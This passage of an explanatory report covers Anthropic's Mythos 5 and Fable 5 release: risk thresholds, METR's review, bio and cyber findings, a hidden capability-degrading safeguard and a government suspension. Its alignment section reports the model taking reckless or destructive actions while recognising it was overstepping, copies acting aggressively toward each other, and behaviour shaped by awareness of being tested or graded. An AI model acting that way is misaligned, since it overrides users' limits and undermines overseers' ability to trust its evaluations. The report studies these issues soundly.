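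Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

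### When Anthropic crossed the threshold

The disagreement is partly about how to read the test. If AI caused more than half of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, then AI alone raised the pace to between about 1.45× and 1.9×. That falls short if "AI-attributable 2×" means that AI alone must double the pace. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, overall progress only has to double, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed".

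METR thought this might have happened well before November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from August, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. 15 July was only 36 days after the Mythos 5 card, although the models may have included a stronger internal one, since Anthropic finished training the first of the three that month.

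Anthropic announced its next public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In their system card, Anthropic again judged that the model had not met the threshold, but added that "this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, in which it said it had determined that "we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both documents and argues that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

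Anthropic based the November determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Version 3.4 of the policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. The June assessment of Mythos 5 relied on past scores and current internal measures, and contained no published forecast of how much the model would speed up work on its successors.

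## Findings on weapons, cyberattacks and alignment, and the dispute over the release

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 in the June release mainly because of its findings on biology and cyberattacks. It judged the model to be below its most serious threshold in both areas, but added safeguards anyway. Its verdict on automated AI research did not itself restrict the release.

### Biological and chemical weapons

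CB-1 is one of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 can do this. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models, and applied the matching protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights.

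CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The main barrier to developing them is now the scarcity of experts, and a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 falls short, but placed it near the threshold and called the decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial aim. Six PhD biologists, each teamed with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. All the teams used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts rated two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated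 that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That fits the result, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. They could also do so by chance if specialists had a modest advantage. Every team used the model, so the exercise does not show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

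Anthropic still said no, mainly because Mythos 5 showed weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, and its designs tended to be too elaborate. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and missed how errors build up over a long project. METR and Anthropic's staff saw similar weaknesses when the model did AI research. Anthropic also had no laboratory evidence on whether the designs would work.

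Anthropic defines CB-2 purely as a test of whether a model can substitute for experts, with no equivalent of the acceleration test for AI research. This matters because Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It also thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

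Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, concluded that the danger CB-2 is meant to catch has probably arrived, even if Mythos 5 does not meet the technical definition. Anthropic's description of what the model can do for expert teams gives his conclusion considerable support. However, in a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It also thought that a determined and highly capable state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

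### Cyberattacks

Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers. In the lower tier, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. In the upper tier, a model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, although it was the strongest model the company had tested on cyber tasks.

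The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos 5 similar to Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Each model completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Neither completed a similar simulation with some basic defences added, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to attack a simulated industrial control system, and Mythos 5 in none.

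Nobody was defending these networks during the tests, and AISI gave the model a starting point and an objective. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly protected networks that an attacker has already entered.

When Anthropic tested whether models could turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Passing a cyber request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes much of the added danger. Anthropic concluded from internal and outside testing that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to defeat.

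### Alignment and awareness of tests

In tests, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. It occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised at the time that it was overstepping. In at least one case, several copies of the model working on maths problems with shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another. Anthropic saw no sign of coherent hidden goals or long-term strategic deception. It rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

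These results are harder to interpret because Mythos 5 often recognises that it is being tested. It mentioned this more often than earlier models did, but sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. During training, it also reasoned more about how its work would be graded. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently otherwise, so good test scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

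Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Staff had used the model in their own work without seeing frequent or new kinds of bad behaviour. Some tests ran on real Anthropic code, and the model seemed to find them hard to tell apart from real work. Anthropic also ran experiments that altered the model's internal activity to make tests seem more realistic. Mowshowitz replied that this reasoning would fail exactly when a model became good enough to hide what it was doing. He was not very worried about Mythos 5, which hides its awareness badly.

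The finding on automated research is less vulnerable to this problem, because Anthropic based it mainly on daily work. Anthropic also looked for cases where the model deliberately underperformed when staff used it, and found none.

### From the verdicts to Fable 5's safeguards

Mythos 5 did not reach the highest risk category in either the biology or the cyber assessment. Anthropic still thought the model too dangerous to offer to everyone without new protections, which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to provide.

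Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of weapons-related requests in biology, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. It arranged for most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to fall back to Opus 4.8, and planned to give vetted researchers access without those filters.

The cyber safeguard uses a small detector, called a probe, that reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a separate language model. Together they determine whether to block the request. These two classifiers cover work that could serve either attack or defence, and they triggered so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5 performed only about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

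The alignment assessment did not lead to a separate classifier. Fallback depends on what the user asks for, so it offers little protection when a model acts recklessly on a harmless request.

Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms to launch sooner. Timothy Lee reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the release, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

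Mowshowitz thought the safeguards sensible but disliked how Anthropic had arrived at them. If a threshold is so high that the company has to act well before a model reaches it, staff must use their own judgement to decide when to act. He thought Anthropic had judged well so far. But a policy like the RSP is meant to commit a company in advance to steps it may not want to take under pressure, and a threshold that high commits it to very little.

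### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic also restricted help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. On page 13 of the original card, it wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic initially planned to make Fable 5's answers less effective rather than have it fall back to another model. It could do this, for example, by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of queries.

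Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, objected on the day of the release in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the biology and cyber filters, which notify users when they trigger. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too. Understanding AI reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called Anthropic's policy "shockingly hostile". Ball later announced that he was joining Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, according to Page, who profiled him for The Free Press.

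Other critics worried about academic work, because a researcher who gets a poor result when measuring Fable 5's abilities needs to know whether the model is weak or Anthropic has weakened it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Futurism, complained that the filters were already affecting its work on running models efficiently. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* defended Anthropic by pointing out that the company's stated target was frontier model development, which is much narrower than AI research as a whole.

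Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the release. In a statement to Wired, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, it apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now trigger the same visible fallback as those about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic corrected the card to reflect this on 11 June, within about 48 hours of publishing it.

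Anthropic explained, in a statement Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version so that it could launch quickly with very few false alarms.

This is an advantage, but the calculation leaves out users who never trigger the safeguard and cannot know they haven't. Mowshowitz argued that if many users start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd, the damage is far greater than one would expect from the 0.03% figure. He would have preferred a visible downgrade even if it affected ten times as many queries. Anthropic did not try to answer this argument, and I find no good answer to it in the company's explanation.

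### Safety rationale and business interest

The reversal changed how the restriction worked but did not remove it. Anthropic justifies the restriction as a safety measure, because it worries that Claude could help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. It raised the same concern earlier, in its February Risk Report. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worries about most are also the most willing to break those terms.

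Lambert saw a commercial motive, describing the release in Interconnects as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". His best evidence was that Anthropic had treated AI development differently from its other safety concerns, in the one area where its customers might become its competitors. The later switch to visible fallback removed that inconsistency, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest because its own staff go on using the unrestricted model to build its successors.

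Mowshowitz thought both motives were probably at work and both legitimate. Outsiders cannot easily tell them apart, because a company would use the same rule to slow a less careful rival as to slow a competitor. One way to distinguish them would be to see who gets an exemption. Lambert, writing as natolambert in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, proposed giving academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. A company concerned only about dangerous competitors would lose little by agreeing. Lambert also wrote that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

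Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic's position. Anthropic thought the model useful enough for AI development that rivals' use of it was a safety concern, yet found that it did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Both can be true, because a model can give a rival valuable help long before it could replace a whole research staff or double the pace of progress. But this means Anthropic was acting on a risk from accelerated AI research at a level of capability well below its own threshold, much as it had done in biology and cybersecurity.

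In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that competing companies keep their trade-offs between capability and safety secret and ask the public to trust them. He called for public funding of open models whose origins and biases people can examine.

### The suspension of 12 June

The day after Anthropic corrected the card, the US government forced both models offline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the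 order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Fortune (2026) also reported that the order stemmed from fears that people could bypass them. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

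None of these accounts cites the card's conclusions on biology, alignment or automated research as a reason for the order, or connects the order with the hidden safeguard. The cyber findings are closer to the government's concern, because bypassing the safeguards matters more when the model is good at hacking. Anthropic had also acknowledged in the card that the safeguards were not perfect. No public evidence shows that officials acted because of anything in the card, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the government's full reasoning.

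On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune reported, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

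By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train another classifier to block the behaviour described in the report that it believed had prompted the order. Anthropic warned in its notice, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.
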